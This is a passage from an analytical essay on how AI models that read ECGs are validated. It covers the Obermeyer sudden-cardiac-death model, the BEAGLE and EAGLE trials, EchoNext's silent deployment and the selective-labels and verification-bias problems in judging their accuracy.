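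The percentages are based on few deaths. In the review-stage test sample of 29,462 patients, 112 died suddenly within a year of an ECG. Most patients had more than one ECG, and the researchers counted each recording separately, so a single death could follow several flagged recordings. Counting recordings makes the percentages look more reliable than counting patients would.

Most people in the sample had never had their ejection fraction measured, which limits how far the model can be compared with it. According to Patient Care Online, 86.1% of the high-risk group had no known low ejection fraction. Dockrill (2026), in *Scientists Discover a Hidden Heart Signal That Can Predict Sudden Cardiac Death*, describes these as patients whom ejection fraction failed to identify, but many of them had no measurement. From the subgroup figures in the review file, about 53% of the flagged ECGs came from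 patients with no measurement on record, 28% from patients with a measurement above 35%, and 19% from patients at or below 35%. The model does add something where there was a scan, because the published death rate among flagged patients with a normal ejection fraction was 6.4%.

The model also misses most sudden deaths. At the review stage, it flagged 20.4% of the ECGs that preceded one, compared with 18.1% for low ejection fraction. The two methods found largely different patients, so a doctor who used both would have caught about 31%. In *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, written testimony to a US House committee, Obermeyer (2025) called the model's predictions "far more accurate than anything doctors use today". The model does outperform ejection fraction, but its advantage looks more modest in these results than he described.

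### Three imperfect records of the same event

In the same testimony, Obermeyer argued that AI is "quite easy to regulate", because anyone with suitable data can check its predictions. Predictions of sudden cardiac death are hard to check this way. A defibrillator can only prevent deaths caused by a dangerously fast or chaotic rhythm in the ventricles, and no available record reliably identifies those deaths. The team therefore tested its predictions against three records with different faults.

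Swedish death certificates cover the whole population, but they can give the wrong cause of death. If more than 30% of the deaths counted in the 7.0% rate were actually strokes or other non-cardiac deaths, the corrected rate would drop below the 4.9% that the team took from the defibrillator trials.

In the United States, the team used about 250,000 ECGs from a health system in San Diego and looked for recorded ventricular arrhythmias instead of deaths. Defibrillators treat these arrhythmias, so the label is closer to what doctors want to know. But an arrhythmia is recorded only if someone is monitoring the patient when it happens, and some episodes stop by themselves without harm. The published AUC was 0.822. Among the riskiest 2.2% of ECGs, 29.1% had a recorded arrhythmia within a year, compared with 3.8% overall.

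For the third test, the team used a hospital registry in Taiwan whose staff had investigated the cause of each cardiac arrest. Its diagnoses were the most careful of the three tests, but they covered only a small number of emergency patients. The registry had 96 ECGs taken before an arrest and about 4,000 from comparison patients. The AUC for arrests caused by an arrhythmia was 0.767.

Using all three sets of records helps because their errors are different. If a network had learned the habits of Swedish doctors filling in death certificates, that would not improve its predictions in San Diego or Taipei. Using all three helps less against an error they share. For instance, very ill people are more likely to appear as cases in any of these records, so a network that recognised general frailty could do fairly well on all of them.

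One referee called the tests outside Sweden "forced" and suggested moving them to the supplement or removing them, because the patients and outcomes differed so much from the Swedish ones. Obermeyer replied that different specialists trust different definitions. Some cardiologists at seminars distrusted death certificates and found the Taiwanese case reviews more convincing, while doctors who implant defibrillators cared most about recorded arrhythmias. The team kept the tests and added warnings. That seems the better choice, as long as readers don't treat the three AUCs as measurements of the same ability.

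Another referee asked how a hospital with no data on its own patients would choose a threshold. In reply, the team applied the Swedish risk cutoff to the US patients unchanged. It flagged 1.8% of ECGs in Sweden and 22.6% in San Diego, where 10.9% of the flagged group had a recorded arrhythmia within a year. Obermeyer attributes the difference to Americans being sicker and having less equal access to care. The model's average predicted risk was 2.9% for the US patients and 0.5% for the Swedish ones, a very large gap to attribute to general health. Differences in ECG machines, or in which patients get an ECG, could have contributed. The US test did not use deaths, so it can't show whether the 2.9% was right.

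Obermeyer co-founded Dandelion Health, the company that maintains the US dataset. He also co-founded the non-profit that hosts the Taiwanese dataset, which other researchers can use freely.

Another way to get better labels is to investigate sudden deaths as they occur, which makes the cause of death more trustworthy. Holmstrom, Chugh and colleagues (2024), in *An ECG-based artificial intelligence model for assessment of sudden cardiac death risk*, used cases that researchers had identified this way around Portland, Oregon, and then collected 1,827 ECGs recorded before those deaths. But the researchers assembled the patients who died and the comparison patients separately, so the ratio between the two groups does not reflect any real population. Such a study can show that a model ranks patients well, but it can't directly give the yearly death rate among flagged patients, which the Swedish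 data supplied.

### Deaths that a defibrillator could not prevent

To find out whether their model was only detecting frailty, Obermeyer and colleagues ran what they call a placebo test. The Taiwanese registry includes cardiac arrests that did not start with an arrhythmia. A model specific to arrhythmias should predict these poorly, while one that detects general illness should predict both kinds of arrest about equally well. At the review stage, the AUC was 0.769 for arrhythmic arrests and 0.585 for the others, not much better than guessing. The test is one of the best ideas in the study, though the arrhythmic result is based on only about 67 ECGs.

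However, a referee noticed that in the Swedish data, sudden deaths rose steeply with predicted risk, while recorded arrhythmias levelled off among the patients at highest risk. The referee asked whether the model was picking up more deaths that no defibrillator could have prevented. Obermeyer accepted that this was possible, but suggested that the patients at highest risk may instead die before anyone records their arrhythmia. He supported this with a simulation in which recorded arrhythmias levelled off in much the same way if doctors caught about 10% fewer of them in the tenth of patients with the highest predicted risk.

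The simulation shows only that missing records could have produced the pattern. Some further evidence comes from Obermeyer and Gossen's *The reinvention of medicine with AI*, a set of slides with review-stage results. After adjustment for age and sex, the high-risk group's yearly rate of sudden cardiac death was 5.4 percentage points higher than other patients', and its yearly rate of death from any cause was 23.7 points higher. So more than three-quarters of the extra deaths were not recorded as sudden cardiac deaths. Some of these may have been arrhythmic deaths recorded under another cause, but it is hard to believe that most were. The model seems to find many people who are seriously ill in general, including some who will die of an arrhythmia. Even if a defibrillator saves such a patient, they may soon die of something else.

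Better monitoring could settle part of this. Obermeyer and Gossen describe plans to have randomly chosen high-risk patients and some low-risk ones wear ECG monitors for two to four weeks. Both groups would get the same monitoring, so a difference in recorded arrhythmias could no longer come from doctors watching one group more closely.

### The data that nobody opened

Researchers who test many versions of a model on the same patients tend to keep the version that happens to work best on those patients, even if the model never trains on them. To guard against this, Obermeyer and colleagues divided the Swedish data into three parts. They trained the model on 30% and evaluated it on another 30% while they developed the analysis. They kept the remaining 40% in a "lockbox" that nobody on the team opened.

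The team submitted the paper with results from the second part. In his letter to the editor with the revised version, Obermeyer proposed to retrain the model on all of the 60% already in use, freeze it, and repeat the main analyses on the lockbox. He said the team would understand if the new results changed the editors' minds.

| | Review stage (trained on 30% of the Swedish data) | Published (trained on 60%) |
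|---|---|---|
| Share of the sample flagged as high-risk | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| Sudden cardiac death within a year, high-risk group | 6.1% | 7.0% |
| Sudden cardiac death within a year, low ejection fraction | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| AUC, sudden cardiac death in Sweden | 0.837 | 0.872 |
| AUC, ventricular arrhythmias in the US | 0.792 | 0.822 |
| AUC, arrhythmic arrests in Taiwan | 0.769 | 0.767 |
| Estimated reduction in sudden death with a defibrillator | 53.7% | 54.4% |

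The Swedish results improved on the lockbox, probably because the final model had twice as much training data. They should have got worse if the team had been fitting its choices to the first test sample. But the lockbox patients came from the same region and years, so this check does not show whether the model works elsewhere.

### Predicted and observed risk

The first version of the paper had no calibration results, and a referee asked for them. A doctor deciding on an operation needs to know whether the chance of sudden death is 7% or 2%.

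One measure the referee requested, the Brier score, turned out to be almost useless. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a death and 0 for survival, so lower is better. The model scored 0.005. But only 0.52% of the ECGs preceded a sudden death, so ignoring the ECGs and giving every patient a risk of 0.52% would also score about 0.005 (0.0052 × 0.9948). Obermeyer acknowledged that the score is hard to interpret for rare outcomes and added another measure. The team sorted the ECGs into ten equal groups by predicted risk and compared the average prediction in each group with the observed death rate. The average gap was 0.1 percentage points, which is small even compared with the base rate of 0.52%.

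The model did much worse for patients with a low ejection fraction. Its predictions differed from the actual rate by an average of 2.5 percentage points, in a group where the actual rate was 4.4%, and these patients died more often than it predicted. A doctor who relied on the model alone could therefore be wrongly reassured about a patient with a weak heart. The ultrasound also still provides information about risk that the model doesn't extract from the ECG.

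### Patients who already had defibrillators

Some patients in the Swedish data already had a defibrillator, and the team used them to estimate whether the device helps high-risk patients. Simply comparing patients with and without one would be misleading, because doctors give defibrillators to people they are worried about. The team instead estimated how much a high-risk ECG adds to the rate of sudden death, and how much higher the rate is in people with a defibrillator generally. They added the two to get an expected rate for high-risk patients with a defibrillator, and compared it with the actual rate.

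Obermeyer and Gossen's slides contain the review-stage numbers, adjusted for age and sex:

expected rate = 0.44% (baseline) + 5.41% (high-risk ECG) + 0.54% (has a defibrillator) = 6.39%

The actual rate was 2.96%, which is 3.43 points lower than 6.39%. This is a reduction of about 54%, and the published estimate is 54.4%.

One referee thought some of the results looked wrong, because defibrillators were associated with slightly more sudden deaths in the regression as a whole but fewer deaths from all causes. Obermeyer replied that doctors use information that is in neither the ECG nor the ejection fraction to pick people at risk of sudden death in particular. He added that the same method, applied to patients with a low ejection fraction, gave a result close to that of randomised trials.

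That is a sensible way to test the method, but the slides give enough numbers to run another check. A defibrillator prevents deaths by stopping arrhythmias, so deaths from all causes should fall by about the same amount as sudden deaths. The results for the high-risk ECG group fit this expectation poorly.

| Patients with a defibrillator (review stage) | High-risk ECG | Low ejection fraction |
|---|---|---|
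| Expected sudden cardiac deaths per year | 6.4% | 4.5% |
| Fall in sudden cardiac deaths | 3.4 points | 1.9 points |
| Expected deaths from any cause per year | 25.9% | 11.2% |
| Fall in deaths from any cause | 13.7 points | 2.5 points |

For patients with a low ejection fraction, all deaths and sudden deaths fall by similar amounts. For those with a high-risk ECG, the fall in all deaths is four times the fall in sudden deaths. Even if defibrillators had prevented every expected sudden death, total deaths would have fallen by only 6.4 points. Unless the death certificates missed a great many arrhythmic deaths, much of the difference must have some other cause.

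The most likely explanation is that doctors avoid implanting defibrillators in patients who are about to die of something else. Since the high-risk ECG group contains many very ill people, those with a defibrillator would tend to be the healthier ones. This is called confounding, where a third factor, here the patient's general health, affects both who gets the treatment and who survives. It could have exaggerated the 54.4% too, because healthier patients probably have fewer sudden deaths. The selection Obermeyer described, in which doctors choose patients at special risk of an arrhythmia, would bias the estimate in the opposite direction. These data can't show which effect is larger, so although the result is a good reason to run a trial, it is a poor basis for predicting its outcome.

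### A sign that doctors can see

To find out what the network was responding to, the team trained a second network to draw heartbeats. The podcast Code & Cure identifies it as a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each example into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the example from them. Small changes to the numbers produce a slightly different but still realistic heartbeat.

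The researchers started with a real ECG from a low-risk patient. They changed the numbers a little in whichever direction raised the first network's risk score, drew the new heartbeat, and repeated this until they had a high-risk version. Because everything else stayed much the same, they could see which features changed as the score rose.

Cardiologists already knew many of the changes, such as axis deviation, a shift in the overall direction of the electrical signal. One new change was in lead aVL, which views the heart from the direction of the left arm. The voltage there normally drops steeply after the main peak of the QRS complex, but in the high-risk versions it fell more gradually and seemed to trail off.

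The team looked for the same shape in real ECGs, because a drawing that one network makes and another scores highly proves nothing about patients. They added up how much the voltage changes from one sample to the next, and how much those changes themselves vary. Both totals are low when the downstroke is slurred. Obermeyer and Gossen report that these two measurements predicted sudden death or ventricular arrhythmias in Sweden, Taiwan and California.

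Both referees questioned the team about this finding. One was surprised that a single lead could be so important and asked how the others performed. The team trained twelve new networks, each on one lead. At the review stage, their AUCs ranged from 0.78 to 0.82, compared with 0.84 for the full model, and aVL was among the weaker leads at 0.79. The slurring measurements also worked about as well in most other leads. Obermeyer wrote that this had challenged the team's prior belief. The change seems to be present across much of the heart's electrical signal and to be easiest for people to see in aVL.

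The other referee pointed out that the shape often accompanies a conduction fault called left anterior fascicular block, which also causes axis deviation. The team had already adjusted for axis deviation and now reported the two effects side by side. The first slurring measurement in aVL still predicted sudden death, about as strongly as axis deviation did. The second measurement in that lead was no longer clearly linked to sudden death, although it was still clearly linked to recorded arrhythmias.

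The discovery restores some of cardiologists' ability to check the AI, because they can look at a trace and judge whether the slurring is there. Researchers can also test the finding on their own patients without the network. This is useful because the team has released the code but not the trained model, so other hospitals can't run the same model on their own ECGs. One referee was disappointed that the model was not released, and Obermeyer explained that the team was unsure how European privacy law would apply to it.

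Cardiologists can check only a small part of what the network uses, though. Each slurring measurement in aVL had an AUC of about 0.58 on its own. Among the 1.8% of ECGs with the most slurring, about 1.5% preceded a sudden death, compared with 6.1% of the 1.8% chosen by the full model. A cardiologist therefore has no good reason to overrule the network just because a flagged patient has no visible slurring. Slurring is more useful as a clue to the biology. It could mean that scar tissue is scattering the electrical impulse, and heart scans of some high-risk patients did show mild, diffuse scarring. Obermeyer told Scientific American that this link is preliminary and that nobody has confirmed it with biopsies.

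### Reactions from other researchers

The most enthusiastic comments in the press came from Changxin Lai, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University who wrote the commentary that accompanied the paper in *Nature*. Dockrill describes Lai as not involved in the study, but according to Scientific American, Lai had also peer-reviewed it. The commentary therefore shouldn't count as a second opinion from outside the review, though this is no reason to distrust it.

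Sumeet Chugh, who directs a cardiac arrest centre at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, was more cautious. He told Scientific American that much more research was needed before doctors could use such findings to decide who gets a defibrillator. Chugh co-wrote the Portland study, so he works on a competing model, but a trial reported by the European Society of Cardiology (2025) supports his caution. In that trial, defibrillators did not reduce deaths among heart attack patients whom doctors had selected partly by abnormal ECG markers, identified without AI.

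Obermeyer told Scientific American that a high-risk score was no reason to have a defibrillator implanted, but that doctors could use the score to choose whom to test further.

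## Testing the patients the AI flags

A follow-up test on flagged patients, called a downstream test, also checks the AI itself, because the result confirms or refutes the AI's output. Prospective studies that use such tests cost far more than searching records, because someone has to find the patients, persuade them to take part and pay for the tests.

### Thirty days with a heart monitor

Some patients whom the Mayo Clinic's neural network seemed to flag wrongly for hidden atrial fibrillation probably had unrecorded episodes, so it was especially important to test the patients it flagged. Peter Noseworthy and colleagues at Mayo looked for those episodes in the BEAGLE trial, which *The Lancet* published as *Artificial intelligence-guided screening for atrial fibrillation using electrocardiogram during sinus rhythm* (2022).

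Yao, Attia and colleagues (2021) describe the design in *Batch enrollment for an artificial intelligence-guided intervention to lower neurologic events*. Software searched health records for people who had had an ECG for any reason, had no diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, and would qualify for drugs to prevent clots if they had it. The researchers invited them in batches, by letter or through the patient website. Volunteers consented online and received a monitor in the post. The researchers aimed to enroll a more representative group than they would have recruited in a clinic. Even so, only people willing to wear a monitor for weeks took part, and those who had noticed their heart fluttering had more reason to agree.

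The 1,003 participants were 74 years old on average and wore the monitor for an average of 22 days. The network sorted them into high-risk and low-risk groups based on their earlier ECGs.

| | High risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| People monitored | 633 | 370 |
| Atrial fibrillation found by the monitor | 48 (7.6%) | 6 (1.6%) |
| People monitored for each case found | 13 | 62 |
| Diagnosed during follow-up (median 9.9 months), participants | 10.6% | 2.4% |
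| Diagnosed during follow-up, matched patients in usual care | 3.6% | 0.9% |

The 7.6% is only informative in comparison with the low-risk group. Many people in their seventies with other risk factors for stroke have undiagnosed atrial fibrillation, and three weeks of monitoring might have found it in 7.6% of them however the researchers had chosen them. The rate of 1.6% in the low-risk group shows that the network separated patients by risk. That group also included 6 of the 54 cases, which gives some idea of how many the network misses. Six is a small number, though, and the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio between the groups runs from about 2 to 12.

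Monitoring only the high-risk group saves less monitoring than the gap between the groups suggests. Monitoring everyone found atrial fibrillation in 5.4% of participants, so monitoring only the high-risk group would have raised the yield by a factor of 1.4. It would have found 48 of the 54 cases with 633 monitors instead of 1,003. Xiaoxi Yao, the trial's senior author, says in Mayo Clinic's *AI-guided screening uses ECG data to detect a hidden risk factor* that repeated intensive monitoring of more than 50 million older Americans is not feasible. If the trial's proportions held across the country, the network would still flag over 30 million of them for monitoring. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more cases.

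The last two rows of the table show instead whether the whole programme finds cases that ordinary care would not. The researchers matched each participant with an eligible patient who had not enrolled but had a similar propensity score, which is a person's estimated probability of being in the study, given their recorded characteristics. Among high-risk patients, the programme roughly tripled the rate of diagnosis.

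Most of that tripling probably comes from wearing a monitor for three weeks, which would find more atrial fibrillation in almost any group. The low-risk participants had nearly the same relative increase, from 0.9% to 2.4%, though that difference could be due to chance. The AI helps by identifying people in whom monitoring finds more cases. Monitoring 100 high-risk people led to about seven extra diagnoses, while monitoring 100 low-risk people led to one or two. Matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded, such as a volunteer's private worry about palpitations.

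In the high-risk group, 92.4% had no atrial fibrillation during monitoring, though some may have had an episode the month after. BEAGLE also did not test whether finding these cases prevents strokes. In Healio's *AI-guided, targeted screening can detect undiagnosed AF in high-risk adults* (2022), Noseworthy calls this the biggest question. Mayo funded the trial and has licensed the algorithm to Anumana, so it has an interest in the answer.

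A smaller Japanese study, *AI-ECG for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, also monitored people at every level of risk. Its 362 participants had come for health checks in Shimizu and wore a monitor for seven days. Eleven had atrial fibrillation. The odds of having it were about nine times as high outside the low-risk group as inside it, but that figure includes people whose first ECG did not show a normal rhythm, for whom the AI gives no risk level. Without them, the ratio fell to about five, with a confidence interval of 0.9 to 27. The result agrees with BEAGLE's, but eleven cases are too few to add much to it.

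### EchoNext's silent deployment

Elias's team found a cheaper way to test EchoNext on current patients, called silent deployment. For eight months, the team ran EchoNext on the ECGs of nearly 85,000 people who had never had an echocardiogram, without showing their doctors the results. The team then waited a year to see whom the doctors scanned and what the scans found.

According to NewYork-Presbyterian, EchoNext rated 9% of these patients, more than 7,500 people, as high-risk. Of those, 55% had a first echocardiogram during the year, and about 74% of these scans found structural heart disease. Physics World's *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025) gives the same figures.

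Silence was important because an alert changes who gets a scan. Suppose 100 patients in 1,000 have the disease, and a model flags 60 of them along with 180 of the 900 healthy patients. Its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity 80%. If doctors see the alerts, they may scan everyone flagged but only a tenth of the rest. They will find all 60 flagged cases but only 4 of the 40 that the model missed. The scanned patients alone will give a sensitivity of 94% (60 out of 64) and a specificity of 29% (72 out of 252). Medical statisticians call this verification bias.

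Silent deployment avoids that error, but about 3,400 flagged patients went the whole year without a first scan, and nobody alerted their doctors. Withholding alerts is easier to defend while it is still unclear whether they are right.

The hospital group also compares the 74% with the rate at which first echocardiograms in general find disease, which is about half as high. This comparison is better evidence than the 74% alone because doctors had chosen the patients in both groups, so that selection can't easily explain the difference. Among people whom doctors already considered worth scanning, scans were roughly twice as likely to find disease in those with a high EchoNext score.

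### The flagged patients nobody scanned

The 74% is a positive predictive value only for the flagged patients whom a doctor decided to scan. Nobody knows whether EchoNext was right about the other 45%. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where the true answer is known only for cases that someone chose to test. Silent deployment does not solve it, because doctors still chose whom to scan based on symptoms, heart murmurs and whatever else they noticed.

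The possible range is easy to work out. The positive predictive value for all flagged patients is:

PPV = (share scanned × disease rate in the scanned) + (share not scanned × disease rate in the unscanned)

PPV = (0.55 × 0.74) + (0.45 × *u*) = 0.41 + 0.45*u*

Here *u* is the unknown disease rate among the flagged patients without a scan. It can be anything from 0 to 1.

| Disease rate among unscanned flagged patients (*u*) | PPV for all flagged patients |
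|---|---|
| 0%: none of them has it | 41% |
| 37%: the same as in first echocardiograms generally | 57% |
| 74%: the same as in the scanned flagged patients | 74% |
| 100%: all of them have it | 86% |

The extremes are not believable, but the data do not rule them out. The width of the range equals the share of flagged patients who were not scanned, so adding more patients would not narrow it. If the team had run EchoNext on ten million people and doctors had scanned 55% of those it flagged, the range would still be 45 points wide.

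Doctors presumably scanned the patients they were most worried about, so the true value is probably below 74%. But people also go without a scan because they miss appointments, move away, can't afford it or die first, and some of them are very ill. The hospital group estimates that scanning the remaining flagged patients might have found about 2,000 more cases "at the same positivity rate", but that rate would give about 2,500. More seriously, the estimate assumes that the unscanned patients are like the scanned ones.

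How much this matters depends on what a hospital wants the AI for. Otabor and colleagues repeat the EchoNext developers' distinction between two uses. As a "gatekeeper", the AI helps decide whether a patient being considered for a scan needs one. As a "safety net", it prompts a scan for someone who would not otherwise get one. Archives of referred patients, like the one Otabor and colleagues used, can test the AI only as a gatekeeper.

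EchoNext's developers present it mainly as a safety net. The patients who would gain most are the flagged ones whom doctors would not have scanned, so a hospital needs to know *u*, which the silent deployment could not provide. The other 55% of flagged patients were scanned anyway, although an alert might have led to an earlier scan.

Missed cases are even harder to estimate. About 77,000 patients were not flagged, so a small change in their disease rate greatly changes the share of all cases that EchoNext caught. Using the 57% from the table gives about 4,300 flagged patients with disease. EchoNext would then have caught 65% of all cases if 3% of the unflagged patients also had disease, but only 36% if 10% did. Some of the unflagged patients had scans too, but again because a doctor was worried about them.

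### Getting the missing answers

The most reliable remedy is to scan a random sample of the flagged patients whom doctors did not scan, and the sample need not be large. Suppose the team had picked 100 of its 3,400 unscanned flagged patients at random and found disease in 40. The rate in the whole unscanned group would then be roughly 30% to 50%, which would put the overall positive predictive value between about 54% and 63%, a range of 9 points instead of 45.

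In practice some people decline testing. If only 60 of the 100 had come, and 24 of them had disease, nobody would know how many of the other 40 had it. Allowing for anywhere from none to all of them widens the range again, to roughly 52% to 70%, before counting sampling error. That is still far narrower than 41% to 86%, but refusals add uncertainty, so researchers should report how many people refused and work hard to bring them in.

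Testing a random sample of flagged patients can't reveal missed cases, so researchers also need to test some patients the AI didn't flag. Elias's team did this in DISCOVERY, which invited patients across the range of AI-predicted risk for an echocardiogram. Patients in such a study are scanned because they were invited, not because a doctor suspected disease. Researchers can compare disease rates at each level of risk, as BEAGLE did with its two groups, to see whether disease becomes more common as the score rises. They don't have to test the same share of every group. If they scan one in ten high-risk patients and one in a hundred low-risk patients, each low-risk result can count ten times as much when they estimate the total number of missed cases.

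Testing people who seem healthy costs money and will put some of them through needless worry and follow-up. This seems acceptable for an ultrasound or a stick-on monitor, but it would be much harder to justify for a test that involves threading a tube into the heart.

Where researchers can't choose whom to test, they may be able to use differences between doctors. *Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2022) examined decisions to test patients for a heart attack. (Obermeyer later led the sudden-death study.) The researchers trained a model to predict each patient's risk and looked for decisions that didn't match the predicted risk. They found that doctors tested many patients who were predictably at low risk and did not benefit. Doctors also left some high-risk patients untested, and in the next thirty days those patients had serious heart problems at rates well above the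 level at which guidelines recommend testing.

Those later heart problems partly replace the missing test results, but they don't prove that every high-risk patient should have been tested. The doctor may have had information that the model lacked. The model did not use ECGs, because only some of the patients had one in the data. When the researchers added the ECGs for those patients, the predicted risk fell for every one of the highest-risk untested patients. So in some of the apparent mistakes, the doctor had probably read a reassuring ECG correctly, and a model that treats untested patients as if they were just like tested ones will overestimate the number of errors.

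To get around this, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used the fact that hospital staff test more readily on some shifts than on others. Patients don't know which kind of shift they will get, so patients on both kinds should be about equally ill. Any difference in outcomes between the two groups should come from the testing.

In an invented example of the method applied to flagged ECG patients, one group of doctors scans 50 of every 100 and finds 37 cases. Another group scans 70 of every 100 and finds 46. The 20 extra scans found 9 extra cases, so the disease rate is about 45% among patients whom the first group would leave unscanned but the second would scan. The second group's results also narrow the range for all flagged patients. That group left only 30 unscanned, so between 46% and 76% must have the disease. If doctors scan the most worrying patients first, the disease should be no more common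 in the last 30 than in the 20 before them, which lowers the upper limit to about 60%.

Comparing shifts doesn't require patients to volunteer, so it is attractive where records are good. But the comparison is valid only if the shifts differ only in how readily they test. If the shift that scans more also works at busier times, when sicker people come in, it may find more cases because its patients are sicker, not because it scans more of them. The comparison also provides no direct evidence about patients whom every doctor would send home, whereas a random sample can include them.

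### One patient and a heart transplant

In June 2026, Elias and colleagues described in *Nature Medicine* one patient whom an AI had flagged. The 45-year-old man came to the emergency department at NewYork-Presbyterian Queens in February 2025 after four days of worsening breathlessness. He had recently been exposed to wildfire smoke, and his chest X-ray looked normal. The doctors treated him for asthma and sent him home.

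EchoNext flagged his ECG as part of SAGE, a trial of the software in emergency departments, and the researchers called him back a week later for an echocardiogram. The Star's *Doctors thought it was asthma. AI flagged a serious heart problem* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article, reports that his heart was pumping out just 10% of its blood with each beat. According to NewYork-Presbyterian, tests found a rare gene variant linked to heart muscle disease and sudden death. Drugs did not stop the decline, and he had a heart transplant six months after the diagnosis.

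The physician Vinay Prasad, in *AI will beat your doctor but a NYTimes story and NatMed paper*, objects that doctors did not need AI for this. The man was a smoker with shortness of breath, a raised blood marker of heart damage and a clearly abnormal ECG. Prasad argues that any such patient should have a full cardiac work-up, including an echocardiogram, and that sending him home was close to malpractice. He also criticises the case report for not naming the marker or giving its level. He still writes "Thank God we had AI" about this patient, and he thinks AI already diagnoses better than many doctors.

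His complaint about the reporting is fair, since the level of the marker helps determine how bad the doctors' mistake was. Even the published accounts of the man's symptoms differ. The hospital group mentioned a productive cough, while The Star said he had been coughing up blood. Prasad also suspects that the notes of the physical examination left out obvious signs of heart failure, but he offers no evidence for that.

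Roxana Mehran, president of the American College of Cardiology, took a position between the two. She told the *New York Times* that the ECG was abnormal and that a cardiologist in a quiet office would have asked for an echocardiogram, but that the abnormality is easy to overlook in a busy emergency room. Elias replied that many ECGs are abnormal and that scanning everyone with one would "probably bankrupt healthcare". He thought it would have been shocking for someone to diagnose severe heart failure from this ECG in an otherwise healthy 45-year-old man.

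This argument is partly about two different claims. The first is that EchoNext finds things in an ECG that cardiologists can't see. The case is weak evidence for this, because at least one leading cardiologist says the ECG called for a scan. The second is that EchoNext catches patients whom a hurried hospital misses, and the case is a good example of that. A program that checks every ECG within ten minutes, at any hour, could be valuable even if a rested cardiologist would do as well. If anything, Prasad's account of poor care supports this second claim.

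In this case, a flag led to a scan that found a disease the doctors had missed, and the patient got treatment. One confirmed case proves that this can happen, but not how often, because nobody writes up the patients who came back for a scan that found nothing, or those who collapsed a month after EchoNext cleared them. Elias told Physics World that every week his team meets patients the software has helped, but the people it missed have no reason to visit his team.

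Even a useless program would produce stories like this if it analysed enough ECGs. The Star reports that Elias's team analyses nearly 500,000 a year. If one in a thousand came from someone with severe, undiagnosed heart disease, a program that flagged 9% of all ECGs at random would pick out about 45 such people every year, and follow-up scans would confirm the disease in each of them. The case also cannot show what would have happened without the flag. A man that ill might well have returned to the emergency department within days, and a second doctor might have ordered the scan.

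## Randomised trials of acting on the AI's output

Nobody can know what would have happened to the man in Queens if EchoNext had not flagged his ECG, but researchers can measure the effect of showing doctors the AI's output across a large group of patients by randomly choosing whose doctors see it. If the groups are large enough, they will be about equally ill at the start, so a later difference between them must come from the output or from luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck would plausibly produce. BEAGLE's comparison with usual care lacked this protection against unequally ill groups because it matched patients by their records instead of randomising them.

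A randomised trial measures the effect of showing the AI's output to a particular set of doctors, who may trust it, doubt it or never open the message. It doesn't test whether the output is true. A network could identify the weak hearts in a clinic perfectly, but showing its output would change nothing if the doctors were already going to send all of those patients for an ultrasound. An alert that is wrong about the heart may still help a patient by sending a doctor back to the bedside, where they notice an infection.

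Researchers therefore compare everyone assigned to one group with everyone assigned to the other, including patients whose doctors ignored the AI. This is an intention-to-treat analysis. Leaving those patients out would bias the comparison, because doctors don't ignore alerts at random. They may ignore alerts for patients who look well or are too frail to treat.

### EAGLE

One of the first large trials was Mayo Clinic's EAGLE, which Yao, Rushlow and colleagues (2021) report in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*. They randomised 120 primary care teams rather than individual patients, so that each clinician had the AI's help with all of their trial patients or with none. Over eight months, 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure had an ECG during ordinary care. The network analysed every ECG, but only clinicians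 in the alert group received the results. In the usual-care group it was in effect deployed silently, so the researchers knew which of those patients it would have flagged and could compare them with the flagged patients in the alert group.

The alert was an email suggesting that the clinician consider an echocardiogram. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, clinicians could find a report in the patient's record with a short explanation of the algorithm and a phone number for questions. They decided whether to order the scan, but got further emails if they neither ordered one nor gave a reason for declining.

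Within 90 days, 2.1% of patients in the alert group were newly diagnosed with low ejection fraction (defined in the trial as 50% or less), compared with 1.6% in the usual-care group. Among the 6% of patients whom the network flagged, the figures were 19.5% and 14.5%. Mayo Clinic puts the overall gain at five extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients screened. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 1.01 to 1.61, so the real gain could be close to zero or about twice that estimate.

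Despite reminders, clinicians in the alert group ordered an echocardiogram for only 49.6% of flagged patients. Some of those who didn't order one will have read the alert and had a good reason to decline. In the usual-care group, 38.1% of flagged patients got a scan without any alert. The alert therefore changed the decision for about 11 or 12 in every 100 flagged patients, fewer than one in five of the 62 whom clinicians would otherwise not have scanned.

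The same figures help with the selective labels problem, because clinicians were assigned at random to the alerts that made them scan more readily. For every 100 flagged patients, the alert group had 11.5 extra scans and 5 extra diagnoses, so about 43% of the extra scans found a low ejection fraction, compared with about 38% of the scans of flagged patients in the usual-care group. It seems that the flagged patients whom clinicians would have passed over were about as likely to have a low ejection fraction as the ones they picked. If that is right, the clinicians' own choice of whom to scan added little once the network had flagged someone. But the estimate of 5 extra diagnoses per 100 comes from only about 700 flagged patients in each group, and allowing for chance, the 43% could be anywhere from about 10% to about 80%. The alerts may also have changed which patients were scanned, not just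 how many.

The overall gain is the product of three quantities:

extra diagnoses = share flagged × increase in share scanned × share of extra scans that find disease

With EAGLE's numbers, this gives 0.06 × 0.115 × 0.43, or about 3 extra diagnoses per 1,000 patients. The trial found 5 per 1,000. Rounding in the published percentages could account for part of the gap, but some of the extra diagnoses were probably in patients the network had not flagged, and the alerts can't easily explain those. The teams in the alert group may have had slightly sicker patients, or taken more interest in weak hearts generally because they knew they were in the trial. Three per 1,000 is therefore the safer estimate of the alerts' own effect.

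### Patients already in hospital

People in hospital are more likely than EAGLE's patients to have a weak heart, but doctors also watch them more closely, which might leave the AI less to find. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that tested this on 13,631 inpatients at a teaching hospital in Taipei whose doctors were not cardiologists. The team used its own network instead of Mayo's. Before the trial, they randomly divided the hospital's possible medical record numbers between the two groups, so a patient's number determined whether the doctor would see an on-screen alert.

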